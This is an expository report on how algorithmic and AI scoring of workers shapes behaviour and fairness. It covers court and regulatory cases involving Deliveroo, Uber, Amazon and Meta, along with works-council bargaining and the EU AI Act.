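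Managers can describe only the tactics they have noticed, and some tricks may still work because no manager has discovered them, so these interviews probably make platforms look more successful than they are. Open collective action, such as a mass log-off, does not depend on secrecy. A platform can't stop it just by closing a loophole, although it can offer higher fees to attract other couriers.

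### How a score changes the work it measures

Fake locations make a score wrong by putting false data into it. A score can also become misleading even when all its data is correct, because workers shift their effort towards whatever it counts.

Suppose couriers A and B each work eight hours a day. A can deliver 20 parcels an hour and B can deliver 18. At first, both deliver for seven hours and spend the eighth helping frail customers and training colleagues. The firm values that hour as much as 30 parcel deliveries, but the new score counts only parcels.

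| | A's parcels | B's parcels | Total parcels | Total value, including help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both help for an hour | 140 | 126 | 266 | 326 |
| Only A helps | 140 | 144 | 284 | 314 |
| Neither helps | 160 | 144 | 304 | 304 |

When the firm introduces the score, B stops helping and delivers for the full eight hours. B now ranks above A, even though A's day is worth 170 parcels to the firm and B's is worth 144. Management sees that total deliveries have risen and sets a target of 142 a day. A could meet it by giving up six minutes of help, and overtake B by giving up 15. But the rest of the hour A spends helping still adds nothing to A's score, so A may well stop helping altogether. If so, deliveries will have risen by 14% since the score began, but the value of the couriers' work will have fallen by 7%.

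In this feedback loop, the score changes what couriers do, their behaviour changes the figures, and management uses the figures to set the next target. By the end, the ranking is correct again because both couriers are doing the same work and A is faster. An audit that checked only the ranking would miss that nobody was helping customers any more.

Gaming can also make the ranking less reliable. Suppose the quality of couriers' work has a standard deviation of 10 points, and random error in their scores has a standard deviation of 5. Real differences in quality then account for 10² ÷ (10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variation in scores. If couriers learn tricks that raise their scores by varying amounts, with a standard deviation of 10 and no relation to quality, that share falls to 10² ÷ (10² + 5² + 10²), or 44%. If the tricks raised every score equally, the share would stay at 80%, though more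 couriers would pass a fixed cut-off. Gaming therefore makes the ranking least reliable when only some workers know the tricks or are willing to use them.

The firm can respond by measuring more. If it gives credit for assisted deliveries, B has a reason to start helping again, but also to log help that nobody needed. The firm may then demand proof, such as a customer's signature, which leaves the couriers less time to help and to deliver. Measuring more is still worthwhile if the new record captures enough real help to make up for the lost time.

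The evidence for parts of this loop is stronger than the evidence for the whole. Goergen and colleagues show that people change how they present themselves for an AI judge, and Dasgupta and colleagues describe platforms changing their systems in response to workers. Neither study followed one workplace to measure how much information its scores lost over time. An employer could measure this by having reviewers assess a random sample of each courier's days, including the help that the score omits, before the score is introduced and every few months afterwards. If the scores rose but the reviewers' assessments did not, the couriers would probably have learned to raise their scores without working better.

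### Unfair, inaccurate or unjust

Workers who complain about a score may mean that it feels unfair, that it is inaccurate, or that it treats someone unjustly. Each complaint needs different evidence, though people often treat them as the same.

Surveys and scenario experiments measure how people feel about an evaluation. Newman and colleagues' participants believed that algorithms leave out context, but the experiments did not test whether any real system did. Mok and colleagues show most clearly that people's feelings about an assessment can differ from its accuracy, because their participants preferred human assessments that were neither more accurate nor less biased than the algorithmic ones. A manager who gives every courier a 5 may also seem fair to nearly everyone, even though the ratings don't show who worked well.

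Checking an evaluator's accuracy requires an independent measure of the work. IZA's *AI as the Evaluator* notes that, by that standard, language models can do better than human raters when the data are structured and partly objective. The volunteers who doubted that an AI could recognise a good message may therefore have been right about fundraising appeals and wrong about other kinds of work. Their reduced effort is evidence that such doubt can harm an employer, but not that the doubt was justified. Likewise, the shorter time people spent on captions for ChatGPT is not evidence of how well ChatGPT graded them.

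Whether a system is unjust depends on how an employer ought to treat people, as well as on what happened. A forecast that lowers a courier's score for having hospital treatment every Friday may be accurate and still unjust. A scanner fault that briefly lowers everyone's recorded rate makes the figures inaccurate, but it need not wrong anyone if the firm corrects them before using them. Majority support doesn't show that a system is fair either, because employees who get on well with a depot's manager may vote to keep a system that is unfair to the few who do not.

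Workers' feelings about the software can still be useful evidence of whether it is accurate and just, especially when they make a specific complaint. An investigator can do little with "I don't trust the software," but can check "The software counted the hour I spent training a colleague as idle time" against the schedule. If the complaint is true, the firm knows which record to correct and can look for other trainers with the same problem.

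## What happened when workers challenged their scores?

A courier who knows that the software counted a training hour as idle time can ask the depot manager to correct the error. If the manager refuses, the courier has to go to a court, an arbitrator or a regulator. American teachers had some success in court against their value-added scores, and disputes in Italy, the Netherlands, France and California have since tested other kinds of evaluation. The outcome each time depended largely on who had to explain how the employer had used the score.

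### Deliveroo's reliability ranking

Deliveroo's riders in Italy used to book their working sessions in advance, and riders with better statistics could book first. Booking opened on Mondays at 11 a.m. for some riders, 3 p.m. for others and 5 p.m. for the rest, when fewer good sessions were left. One statistic measured how often riders worked at the busiest times, and another, reliability, measured how often they turned up for sessions they had booked. Riders could cancel up to 24 hours ahead without harming their reliability figure, but missing a session without that notice lowered it, whatever the reason.

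If a rider books 20 sessions and misses two, their reliability score falls to 90%, whether they had a fever, joined a strike or overslept. A striking rider could protect the score only by cancelling a day ahead, which would free the session for another rider and weaken the strike.

Unions in the CGIL, Italy's largest union confederation, sued Deliveroo. The company answered that riders were self-employed and free to choose their sessions, that it had already dropped the booking system in November 2020, and that the unions had not identified any rider who had suffered discrimination.

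The Bologna labour court ruled for the unions on 31 December 2020. It found *indirect discrimination*, which occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. The protected ground was personal belief, which the court interpreted to include union activity. The formal finding concerned strikers, but the court also criticised the system for treating sick riders like those who simply did not show up.

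Deliveroo made exceptions for some riders after accidents and for platform failures. The court took this as evidence that the company could consider reasons for absence when it wanted to. Deliveroo had therefore chosen to disregard strikes and illness, and the unions could prove this from the rule itself, without working out any individual rider's lost earnings.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publicise the ruling, but this could not give riders back the sessions they had missed under the old system. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority separately fined the company €2.5 million over its handling of riders' data, partly because it had not been open enough about its algorithms.

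### Uber, Ola and Article 22

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola relied on data protection law. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Other articles entitle them to meaningful information about the logic of the decision.

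Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged signs of fraud. The drivers, most of them British, denied wrongdoing and complained that nobody had heard their explanation. Without context, a driver who works outside a nightclub where passengers keep wandering off may look the same as one who is dishonestly collecting cancellation fees, because both have many cancelled trips. Ola gave drivers a fraud probability score and automatically deducted money from their earnings for trips it considered invalid.

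Uber replied that its own specialists had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not established the reviewers' qualifications or what they had contributed to the outcome, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers. The court also rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding an explanation.

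In practice, the judgment mainly gave the drivers a right to information they could use to dispute the fraud accusation. It did not establish that they were innocent. In October 2023, after further litigation, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not complied properly and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

An employer might try to avoid Article 22 by having software calculate the score and a manager sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a depot manager who cancels shifts whenever the software recommends it. But Article 22 regulates only how much of the decision a person makes, so it doesn't apply if a manager properly examines the courier's week, even if that manager then ignores the closed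 bridges.

### Scan speeds at Amazon's French warehouses

In France a regulator brought the challenge. The country's data protection authority examined three indicators that Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, calculated from workers' hand scanners:

- an error whenever a worker scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one;
- idle time, when a scanner was inactive for ten minutes or more;
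- shorter interruptions of between one and ten minutes.

A worker who scans two items within a second may be careless or may have two small items in hand. The authority objected that such precise measurement could require workers to justify even brief interruptions. It also found that Amazon's keeping the detailed data and resulting statistics on every worker for 31 days was excessive. The authority accepted that supervisors could use real-time data to help someone in difficulty, but found that they did not need every detail of the past month to plan work or appraise staff.

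The authority fined Amazon €32 million on 27 December 2023 for these practices and for failings in how it informed temporary workers and ran its video surveillance. Amazon called the authority's conclusions factually incorrect and said such warehouse management systems are standard in the industry and necessary for safety, quality and efficiency. It said it would switch off the indicator for fast scanning and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. It also contested the fine before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, so it may have finally owed a different amount.

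The authority wanted Amazon to measure less and did not ask it to collect the reason for each pause. This differs from the remedy that the case of the couriers' bridges seemed to call for. Measuring less reduces the number of pauses that anyone has to explain, but it also leaves fewer records for a worker who wants to prove that a conveyor had stopped.

### The allegations against Meta

Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. On 13 July, 26 of the employees selected for layoff sued anonymously in a federal court in northern California. According to *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, a commentary by the law firm Carlton Fields, all 26 say that in the previous two years they had taken or sought protected leave, or had asked for a change at work to accommodate a disability. *26 Meta employees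 sue* (Ortutay and Olson, 2026) counts eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave, four men who had taken parental leave and one woman who had cared for a relative.

The workers allege that Meta used several internal systems together to score, rank and select people. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists them:

- Metamate, an assistant built on a large language model;
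- "second brain" agents trained on employees' own messages and documents;
- productivity scores based on keystrokes, mouse activity, screen content, browser history and messages;
- dashboards of each employee's use of AI tokens, the small units of text that language models process;
- AI-assisted tools for performance reviews.

Their central complaint is that Meta did not pause these measures while people were on leave. Someone at home with a new baby types nothing on a work laptop and uses no tokens, so the totals fall. If Meta treated those totals as performance, it made the same mistake as an employer who counts days of absence as days of zero output. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes a passage in which the workers also say that the list did not come from managers who knew the work.

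Token use would be a doubtful measure of performance even for people who were never away. An engineer who solves a problem with one good prompt uses fewer tokens than a colleague who needs twenty attempts. But the workers' legal claims depend on how the measure affects people with disabilities or people on leave, because a poor measure is not necessarily discriminatory.

Some individual accounts fit the workers' theory better than others. Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs* describes an engineer who said his ratings fell after he took leave to recover from an injury, as the theory predicts. A manager in the same article said he was laid off barely two weeks into a medical leave. Missing two weeks, about 4% of a year, would hardly change an annual score, but it would remove nearly half the activity from a score covering the past 30 days.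 His claim therefore depends heavily on which period Meta's systems covered, if Meta used them at all.

Another plaintiff alleges that a manager discouraged him from taking medical leave by warning that it would get him selected for the coming layoffs. If that is true, the manager's threat would be illegal even if Meta had never used software to evaluate workers.

### Meta's answer

Meta says people made the layoff decisions. Its main evidence is a declaration by Linh Doan, a human resources director at the company. Sellers reports that Doan said business leaders chose whom to lay off using documented, neutral criteria: job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, job function, specialised skills and the efficiency of reporting structures. Doan also said that AI made none of these decisions and that Meta chose none of the plaintiffs because of leave, disability or another protected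 characteristic.

Wiessner (2026) reports in *... if AI fires you, proving it is the hard part*, an analysis for Reuters, that the company has also denied using employees' AI usage to identify people for layoffs or conduct performance reviews. If that denial is accurate, the token dashboards are not relevant to the case.

The two accounts conflict less than they appear to, because Meta's list of criteria includes past performance ratings. Suppose an engineer worked for seven months of 2025 and spent five on parental leave. An AI-drafted summary presents the seven months' work as a full year's, and the manager gives a 3 instead of a 4. The next spring, a director who doesn't know about the leave selects the lowest-rated engineers for layoffs, including this one. A person made that choice using a documented criterion, but the engineer still lost the job because of the leave. Nobody has shown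 publicly that this happened at Meta. But Doan's statement that AI made no selection decision would not rule it out, so an investigator would have to examine how the ratings came about as well as how the leaders used them.

The defense that "people decided" also has different legal effects in Europe and the United States. Under Article 22, Uber needed to show genuine human involvement. American leave and discrimination laws apply whether a person or software makes the decision. Carlton Fields explains that, under the Family and Medical Leave Act, an employer may not treat protected leave as a "negative factor" in any employment decision, including a layoff. A manager who counted the leave against a worker would break that rule even without using software.

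### Disparate impact

Part of the workers' case against Meta relies on *disparate impact*, the American counterpart of the indirect discrimination that the Bologna court found. The Supreme Court recognised this doctrine in 1971, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act. Under it, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it falls more heavily on a protected group and the job does not require it. The workers therefore do not have to show, for this part of their case, that Meta wanted to remove people who took leave. Title VII covers sex but not leave as such, so their lawyers argue that recording absences as weak performance harms women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave.

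An invented example shows why this can be hard to detect. A company lays off 10% of employees who took no leave and 30% of those who did, but treats men and women with the same leave history identically.

| | Laid off after taking leave | Laid off without taking leave | All laid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 women | 30 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 120 (12.0%) |
| 1,000 men | 12 of 40 | 96 of 960 | 108 (10.8%) |

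Taking leave triples the risk of losing the job, but the gap in job loss between women and men is only 1.2 percentage points. With 2,000 employees, the standard error of that gap is about 1.4 points, so it could easily be chance. The gap between people who took leave and people who did not is 20 points, with a standard error of about 4, which is very hard to explain by chance. A lawyer who knew only each person's sex and whether they kept their job would probably miss the problem, but would see it at once with the leave records.

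In a company of 80,000 people with the same proportions, the gap between the sexes would also be unmistakable, because its standard error would fall to about 0.2 points. Even then, Meta could reply that it had closed teams in which more people happened to be on leave. A fair test would therefore compare people who took leave with colleagues who had the same job function and level, and similar ratings before the leave began.

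The federal government has become less willing to bring disparate impact cases. The Trump administration has told agencies to give them a low priority, arguing that disparate impact undermines meritocracy, and Ortutay and Olson report that the EEOC has dropped some workers' cases as a result. Workers can still sue on their own. Several states forbid disparate impact under their own laws, and California has also adopted rules about automated decision systems that cause it. But a private plaintiff has to obtain the company's data without an agency's investigative powers.

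### What Judge Orrick decided

All 26 workers had signed agreements to settle disputes with Meta by *arbitration*, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. *'Wave of the Future'* (Black, 2026) reports that they had already begun arbitration with the American Arbitration Association. The agreements left them a narrow right to ask a court for temporary protection, and they asked Judge William Orrick to stop Meta from ending their employment until the arbitrators had ruled. The first terminations were due on 22 July.

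On 17 July Orrick refused to issue a temporary restraining order, a short emergency order that would have kept the workers in their jobs. He had to consider the strength of their claims, whether they faced harm that could not be repaired later, the balance of hardship between the two sides, and the public interest. On the first point he found "serious questions going to the merits", which means the claims deserve a proper examination but not that the workers will probably win. The workers' lawyers presented this as confirmation that the core of the case was moving forward, which is fair, though Orrick did not find that Meta had discriminated.

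The request failed mainly on the second point. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*, an account by another law firm, lists the five harms the workers described. Orrick held that an arbitrator could later compensate them for losing health insurance, protected leave, unvested shares and the job itself, through damages, back pay or similar relief. The legal test is whether compensation is possible, even if a worker who needs treatment in August might not receive insurance money until the following year.

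Orrick treated the fifth harm, the loss of immigration status, differently. Four of the plaintiffs had work visas that Meta sponsored. After losing their jobs, they would have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the United States. Orrick thought this harm was probably irreparable, and ordered Meta to explain by 23 July how and why it had selected the four. The order, which Outlook Business called partial relief, required only this explanation and did not keep any of the four in work.

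The judge then considered a *preliminary injunction*, a longer-lasting order that could have restored the workers' jobs until arbitration ended. At the hearing on 24 August, he said they were unlikely to get one. Miller (2026), in *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, reports that the evidence so far had not persuaded the judge that the workers would probably succeed. The judge also thought arbitration was a better place for their claims, including their request for an independent audit of the layoffs.

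| Question | What the workers allege | What Meta says | Where the judge stood by 24 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selected people? | AI systems scored, ranked and selected them | Business leaders did, and AI made no selection decision | He accepted Meta's account for the time being, because the workers had no evidence to rebut it |
| Did leave or disability count? | Scores fell during leave and fed into the selection | It selected none of the plaintiffs for such a reason | Serious questions, but not a probable win for the workers |
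| Could later compensation repair the harm? | No, for all five kinds of loss | Yes, and the harm to visa holders is speculative | Yes for four kinds, but probably not for lost immigration status |

That hearing is the latest reported step in the case as of December 2026. The arbitrators have published no finding on whether software influenced the layoffs, and their decisions may never become public. No report describes what happened to the four visa holders. For any of them whose job ended on 22 July, the 60 days ran out on 20 September, less than four weeks after the hearing, so even a complete win in arbitration may come too late to keep them in the country.

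### Proving what the software did

Orrick said the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened," a phrase that both Black and Wiessner quote. An employee can know that she took leave in January, that her rating fell in March and that Meta selected her in May, but she usually can't know whether anybody looked at her keystroke score in between. The workers' lawyers said that Meta holds virtually all the relevant information, and publicly asked current and former employees to tell them how the company had used AI.

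The number of plaintiffs is also weak evidence of whether the selection was fair. Suppose one in ten Meta employees had taken leave or sought an accommodation in the previous two years. If the company had chosen 8,000 employees to let go at random, about 800 of them would have been in that group. Twenty-six plaintiffs could therefore come from either a fair selection or a very unfair one. Determining which it was would require the full list of employees Meta kept and let go, with their leave records.

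An arbitrator can order Meta to disclose evidence, and Orrick wrote that such disclosure would be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses. But the hearings are individual and confidential. An arbitrator deciding one engineer's claim might order the company to hand over that engineer's ratings but consider data on 8,000 other people excessive. Even if one engineer's lawyers obtained proof of a general fault, the next plaintiff might have to start again. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who has no part in the case, told Wiessner that "you have no way of sharing that information with other employees".

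Companies say that arbitration is faster and cheaper than court, which can matter to a worker with no salary. Brian Markovitz, a lawyer who specialises in pay and discrimination cases, told Black that arbitrators tend to favour companies such as Meta that appear before them repeatedly. The secrecy of arbitration makes that claim hard to check. The secrecy could also hurt Meta, because an audit that cleared the company would do little for its reputation if nobody outside the hearing could read it.

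Workers in the European disputes had an easier task than the Meta workers. In Bologna the rule on late cancellations was known, and under European discrimination law an employer has to disprove discrimination once the claimant has established facts that suggest it. In Amsterdam the drivers had a legal right to an explanation, and Uber had to show that its reviewers had done something substantial. The French authority could inspect Amazon's systems itself. The Meta workers asked for an emergency order within days of filing suit, before they had seen any internal documents, so their failure to get it is weak evidence about what the documents contain.

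Arbitration agreements do not cover everyone whom software evaluates. Job applicants are suing Workday, which sells software for managing staff, in open court. They say its screening tools discriminated against them, which Workday denies. The applicants had no arbitration agreement with Workday because they were applying to its customers, so their lawyers can seek evidence about many applicants at once. An employee who signed such an agreement on the first day of work doesn't have that option.

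If the Meta workers obtain the company's data, the access logs and the ratings would be especially useful. The logs could show whether the people who drew up the list opened the productivity scores or the AI-drafted reviews, and when. The ratings would let an auditor repeat the selection after correcting for leave. Suppose a team of 50 had to lose its five lowest-rated members, and one of the five had been away for four months. The auditor would recalculate that person's rating from the eight months worked and check whether they were still in the bottom five.

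Both checks depend on old records. Companies replace their AI tools often, and a new version of an assistant may summarise the same year's work differently, so the workers asked Orrick to order Meta to preserve its data. The checks would also miss some influences. If a director saw a colleague's dashboard in a meeting in April and remembered a low number, that would not appear in any log, and the director might sincerely declare that the decision had nothing to do with AI.

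## Who decides what counts as relevant?

A court or an arbitrator reviews a score after an employer has used it. By then, people in several organisations have chosen which facts could affect the score, and most of them have never met the worker.

### The decisions behind one warning

Suppose a courier works 40 hours in a week and delivers 527 parcels, but spends six of those hours training a new colleague on the dispatcher's orders. The software divides 527 by 40, gets 13.2 parcels an hour and issues a warning because the minimum is 16.

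The employer chose parcels per hour as the goal, so the evaluation counts speed but leaves out training, even though the employer asked for the training. CEPS observes that most systems encode the employer's constraints, such as predicted demand and cost ceilings, and that many focus on speed and cost because these are easy to measure.

The software's vendor set the categories. Suppose couriers can log time as "break" but not as "training", and the app counts everything except breaks as delivery time. If couriers could log training and the app excluded it too, the software would divide 527 by 34 hours and get 15.5.

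In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) studied AnalyticsTech, their name for a real vendor of about 50 people that sets such categories. The company places sensors around a warehouse and on workers' bodies, and its algorithm sorts the data into movements such as walking, bending and lifting. The software combines these into indicators, including waiting time. A worker who stands still to advise a colleague might well appear to be waiting.

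Customers supply the ratings, but someone else usually writes the question. Customers asked "How was your delivery?" may rate lateness and packaging as well as the courier, while "Was the courier polite?" covers only the courier's manners. Neither question goes to a new colleague the courier has trained, who is the only person able to rate that training.

If a language model then drafts the courier's review, its developer also influences the result. GPT-5-mini gave more than half of the workers in the typing experiment the middle rating when nobody had defined the labels. An employer that buys a review tool probably did not choose that tendency, which may change when the vendor switches to a newer model.

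Finally, the depot manager set the limit. Lowering it from 16 to 15 would not have helped this courier, and neither would a training code on its own:

| | Limit of 16 | Limit of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| No training code (13.2 an hour) | Warning | Warning |
| Training code (15.5 an hour) | Warning | No warning |

For a different result, the courier would need the vendor to add the missing code and the firm to lower its limit. Neither change would have been enough alone, so the vendor and the manager could each truthfully say that and blame the other.

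### Letting the employer decide

An employer has a strong claim to choose what a job is for. A firm that delivers medicines may want its couriers to wait at the door, for example, while one that delivers leaflets may not. The employer pays the wages and loses customers if it rewards the wrong thing. It can also change a bad measure within a week, whereas a legislature might take years.

Somebody has to set the weights. Suppose courier A scores 90 for speed and 50 for care, and courier B scores 70 and 90. If speed has 70% of the weight and care has 30%, A leads 78 to 76. If speed has 60% and care has 40%, B leads 78 to 74. The couriers tie when speed has two-thirds of the weight, and delivery data cannot show whether its weight should be higher or lower than that.

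CEPS accepts that employers will use software to pursue goals, but argues that the important questions are what the software optimises and who decides. It proposes including workers' aims, such as preferred hours, tasks they want to learn and minimum rest periods. Standard methods can handle several goals at once. They can treat a rest period as a fixed limit or as one more weighted goal, but a large enough gain in deliveries would outweigh a weighted goal. CEPS also calls the technology inherently neutral. That is fair for the mathematics of optimisation but less so for a finished product, whose categories and defaults are set before it reaches the depot.

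The main objection to leaving the choice with employers is that they bear only part of the cost of their mistakes. Suppose a delivery firm would have to spend €3,000 a year to include data on road closures when it scores couriers. Without that data, unjustified warnings cost the firm €1,000 a year to replace couriers who leave, and cost the couriers €5,000 a year in lost shifts. Adding the data would prevent €6,000 of losses, but the firm would be €2,000 worse off, so it has a reason not to fix the error.

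Defenders of the employer's authority can answer that unfair warnings also hurt the firm, because couriers will avoid a firm known for them or demand higher pay to work there. This is a good reply where workers have other jobs to go to and can see how the score works. If they can't see how it works, they can't compare one employer's score with another's. Compulsory disclosure therefore strengthens the case for letting employers choose what counts as relevant.

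### Letting the law rule facts out, or in

Some protections should not depend on what an employer finds profitable. If one delivery firm makes allowances for pregnancy and its rival doesn't, the first firm pays more to deliver the same number of parcels. A law that binds both removes that disadvantage. It also protects workers who are too few to have influence in a negotiation, such as the only courier at a depot who needs hospital treatment every Friday.

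However, legislators have to write general rules in advance, and a rule that excludes a fact can hurt the people it is meant to protect. For example, a ban on processing any information about illness stops software from marking a courier down for being ill, but also prevents it from making allowances for the illness.

Lawmakers can avoid this by regulating how employers use a fact, as American leave law does with the dates of an absence. A law can also require employers to take a circumstance into account. A 2021 California law on warehouse quotas counts time that workers spend complying with health and safety rules as productive time for any quota or monitoring system. If a worker stops scanning to clear a blocked exit as those rules require, the employer may not treat the gap as idleness. The employer also may not enforce a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or going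 to the toilet.

Rules like these suit circumstances common to thousands of workplaces. No legislature will pass a law about the bridges in one city, so someone closer to the work has to decide whether they are relevant.

### Deciding together

Workers know the work firsthand, and because a wrong score costs them money, they have a reason to insist on a correction. But a courier who objects alone risks annoying the manager who applies the scoring formula, so the usual proposal is to negotiate through a union or a works council.

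German law gives works councils, which employees elect to represent them, unusual power over what counts as relevant. According to *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (Brenscheidt, 2026), a guide for personnel executives, any workplace with at least five employees can elect a council, and its right of *co-determination* allows it to veto measures rather than just be consulted. Under the Works Constitution Act, that right covers technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, whether or not it uses AI. If the council and the employer deadlock, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair can settle the dispute. A separate provision requires the council's consent to general principles for evaluating staff. A council can therefore bargain over which circumstances count in an evaluation, as well as which software the employer buys. Since 2021, councils have also had stronger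 rights to bring in outside experts on AI.

Krzywdzinski and colleagues show what such bargaining can achieve. A logistics company with more than 10,000 employees, which they call LogisticsCorp, wanted to use AnalyticsTech's sensors to find out where its sites lost time. Its central works council examined the software and agreed to a trial at four sites, provided that each site's own council consented. Management and the councils then signed an agreement with three main conditions:

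- workers could refuse to take part;
- the data stayed anonymous, and the company could not use it to monitor individuals;
- nobody recorded workers during breaks.

The software could follow individuals in real time, but under the agreement, management could not use a worker's pace to judge that worker. It used the measurements to shorten walking routes, install better racking and decide where it needed new machines.

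Management had its own reason to seek consent. Engineers told the researchers that workers who distrusted the measurements removed sensors, refused to wear them or deliberately worked slowly. Such sabotage produces bad data, so an agreement can improve the measurements as well as the working conditions.

An OECD experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, Milanez had workers in three German manufacturing firms try a simulated management system. Workers, managers and works council representatives then discussed how to change it, and agreed on a design that they believed would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs. That is encouraging, but they were judging a simulation, and employers in Germany are used to such negotiations.

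Employers object that negotiation is slow. According to heise's *AI Turbo in Operation*, Krzywdzinski has answered that consultation may sometimes delay a new system but is worth the time. The LogisticsCorp case supports this, since a rushed measurement might have failed. A delay is harder to defend when the existing system is unfair, because workers keep receiving unfair scores during the negotiations.

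A bigger problem is that few firms have works councils. A study by the German trade union federation found them in only 7% of firms, according to *German Companies Actively Thwart Works Councils as EU Pay Deadline Slips* (2026). Large firms are much more likely to have one, so the share of employees with a council is higher, but a courier at a small subcontractor probably has nobody to negotiate for them.

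Even at LogisticsCorp, workers lost influence as the project went on. The engineers needed workers' knowledge and cooperation to collect the data, but then worked out the improvements with data analysts and local managers, without the workers. Workers called themselves "lab rats", and they accepted the project because they trusted the council and their shift leaders, not because they understood why the company was measuring them. Krzywdzinski and colleagues formally interviewed managers and technical staff but spoke to workers only informally, so there is less evidence of the workers' views. Still, the agreement had limited what management could do with the data but had not given workers a part in interpreting it.

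### Leaving room for people who know the work

Someone who has done the job can often recognise a circumstance that no agreement foresaw. At LogisticsCorp, an engineer explained that the algorithm does not show what is good or bad in a process. The engineers visited the site and talked to people before measuring anything, and afterwards they looked for faulty readings that produced implausible results. An employer should expect to need at least as much judgement to decide whether a person works well as these engineers needed to decide where to put a shelf.

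Discretion may also be part of doing a job properly. A nurse who sits with a frightened patient is following a professional standard, but a manager with no nursing experience might record the time as delay. On this view, experienced nurses should decide when such time counts, just as they decide what good care is.

People with discretion may favour their friends, and a manager's rating often reflects the rater more than the worker. Experts can also defend an outdated way of working because it is the one they learned.

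Supporters can reply that discretion need not be secret or unlimited if experienced couriers record their reasons and colleagues check a sample. Such checks work for a reason like a blocked road, but less well for judging how much it matters to help a frail customer, because two honest couriers may disagree and neither can prove the other wrong.

The employer must also decide whose expertise to trust. At LogisticsCorp, knowledge moved to the engineers at head office. Krzywdzinski and colleagues warn of an "expertocracy" in which improvement workshops with workers come to seem unnecessary. An employer could claim to respect craft knowledge and still leave the decisions to people who no longer practise the craft.

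### Is generosity about pay an error?

These positions lead to different readings of the typing experiment. Supervisors rated workers 9.7 points higher when the rating set a bonus, while the language model's ratings hardly changed. The task was to estimate a percentage, so the extra points were an error when measured against the workers' true results. But a supervisor who is deciding someone's pay must also decide how to handle uncertainty.

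A page of ten images leaves a good deal of it. Even the best estimate of a worker's true percentage has a standard deviation of about 11 points. A supervisor who thinks it equally bad to underpay and to overpay should choose the middle of the likely range. One who thinks underpaying is worse should choose a higher rating, at the point where

chance that the true figure is below the rating = *u* ÷ (*u* + *o*).

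Here *u* is how bad it is to underpay by one point, and *o* is how bad it is to overpay by one. If the uncertainty follows the normal curve, adding 9.7 points puts the rating above the true figure about 81% of the time. That is the right choice for someone who considers underpaying about four times as bad as overpaying (0.81 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.3). A rating that looks biased as an estimate can therefore be a sensible decision about pay, though the supervisors may not have reasoned this way, and some may simply have wanted to be kind.

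Replacing the supervisors with the model would remove their generosity. For an average worker, the part of pay that depends on the rating would fall from about $1.04 to $0.85. An employer could make that cut without anyone deciding to pay people less.

If the employer should decide what counts as relevant, then whether managers were wrong to add ten points depends on what the employer asked them to do. Adding the points was an error that cost the employer money if the managers were told to estimate output, but it was part of their job if they were given a budget to reward people as they saw fit.

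A legislator would have little reason to object if everyone got the extra points, but good reason if some groups got them more often. Suppose men and women do equally good work, but a manager gives 9.7 extra points to eight out of ten men and five out of ten women. The men gain 7.8 points on average and the women 4.9, even though each increase might look harmless on its own.

A works council would probably welcome generosity but want it written into a rule, for example that nobody loses a bonus on the evidence of fewer than ten days' work. Someone who trusts craft knowledge would first ask whether the manager was being generous. A manager who knew that the sampled page had a short time limit would be correcting an error by raising the rating.

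These answers are easier to reconcile if the firm keeps the estimate separate from the payment. For a worker who got 30% right on the sampled page, it could record an estimate of 36% and still pay the bonus as if the figure were 45%. Generosity is then a legitimate choice if whoever makes it has authority over the money and treats everyone in the same position alike. Inflating the estimate instead is a mistake even when the motive is good, because another manager may later use it to decide whom to train or lay off.

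### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software as "high-risk" if its purpose is to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, to decide on promotion or dismissal, or to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or traits. Its maker must meet standards for data quality and documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using it on them. An employer could meet all these duties without taking the closed bridges into account.

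The duties also do not apply yet. The EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers employment. Systems already on the market by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives vendors a reason to start selling before the deadline and avoid major redesigns after it.

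Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that the Act does not cover management tools that fall outside its definition of AI. A spreadsheet that flags any courier who delivers fewer than 16 parcels an hour would probably fall outside it, although its warning can harm a courier as much as one from a language model.

The EU AI Act rules out one kind of evidence about workers. Since February 2025, it has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data, such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in Madrid therefore may not use AI to score its advisers on how cheerful they sound. The ban does not cover software that analyses only the words in a transcript, so a vendor could still offer a "positivity" score from the text.

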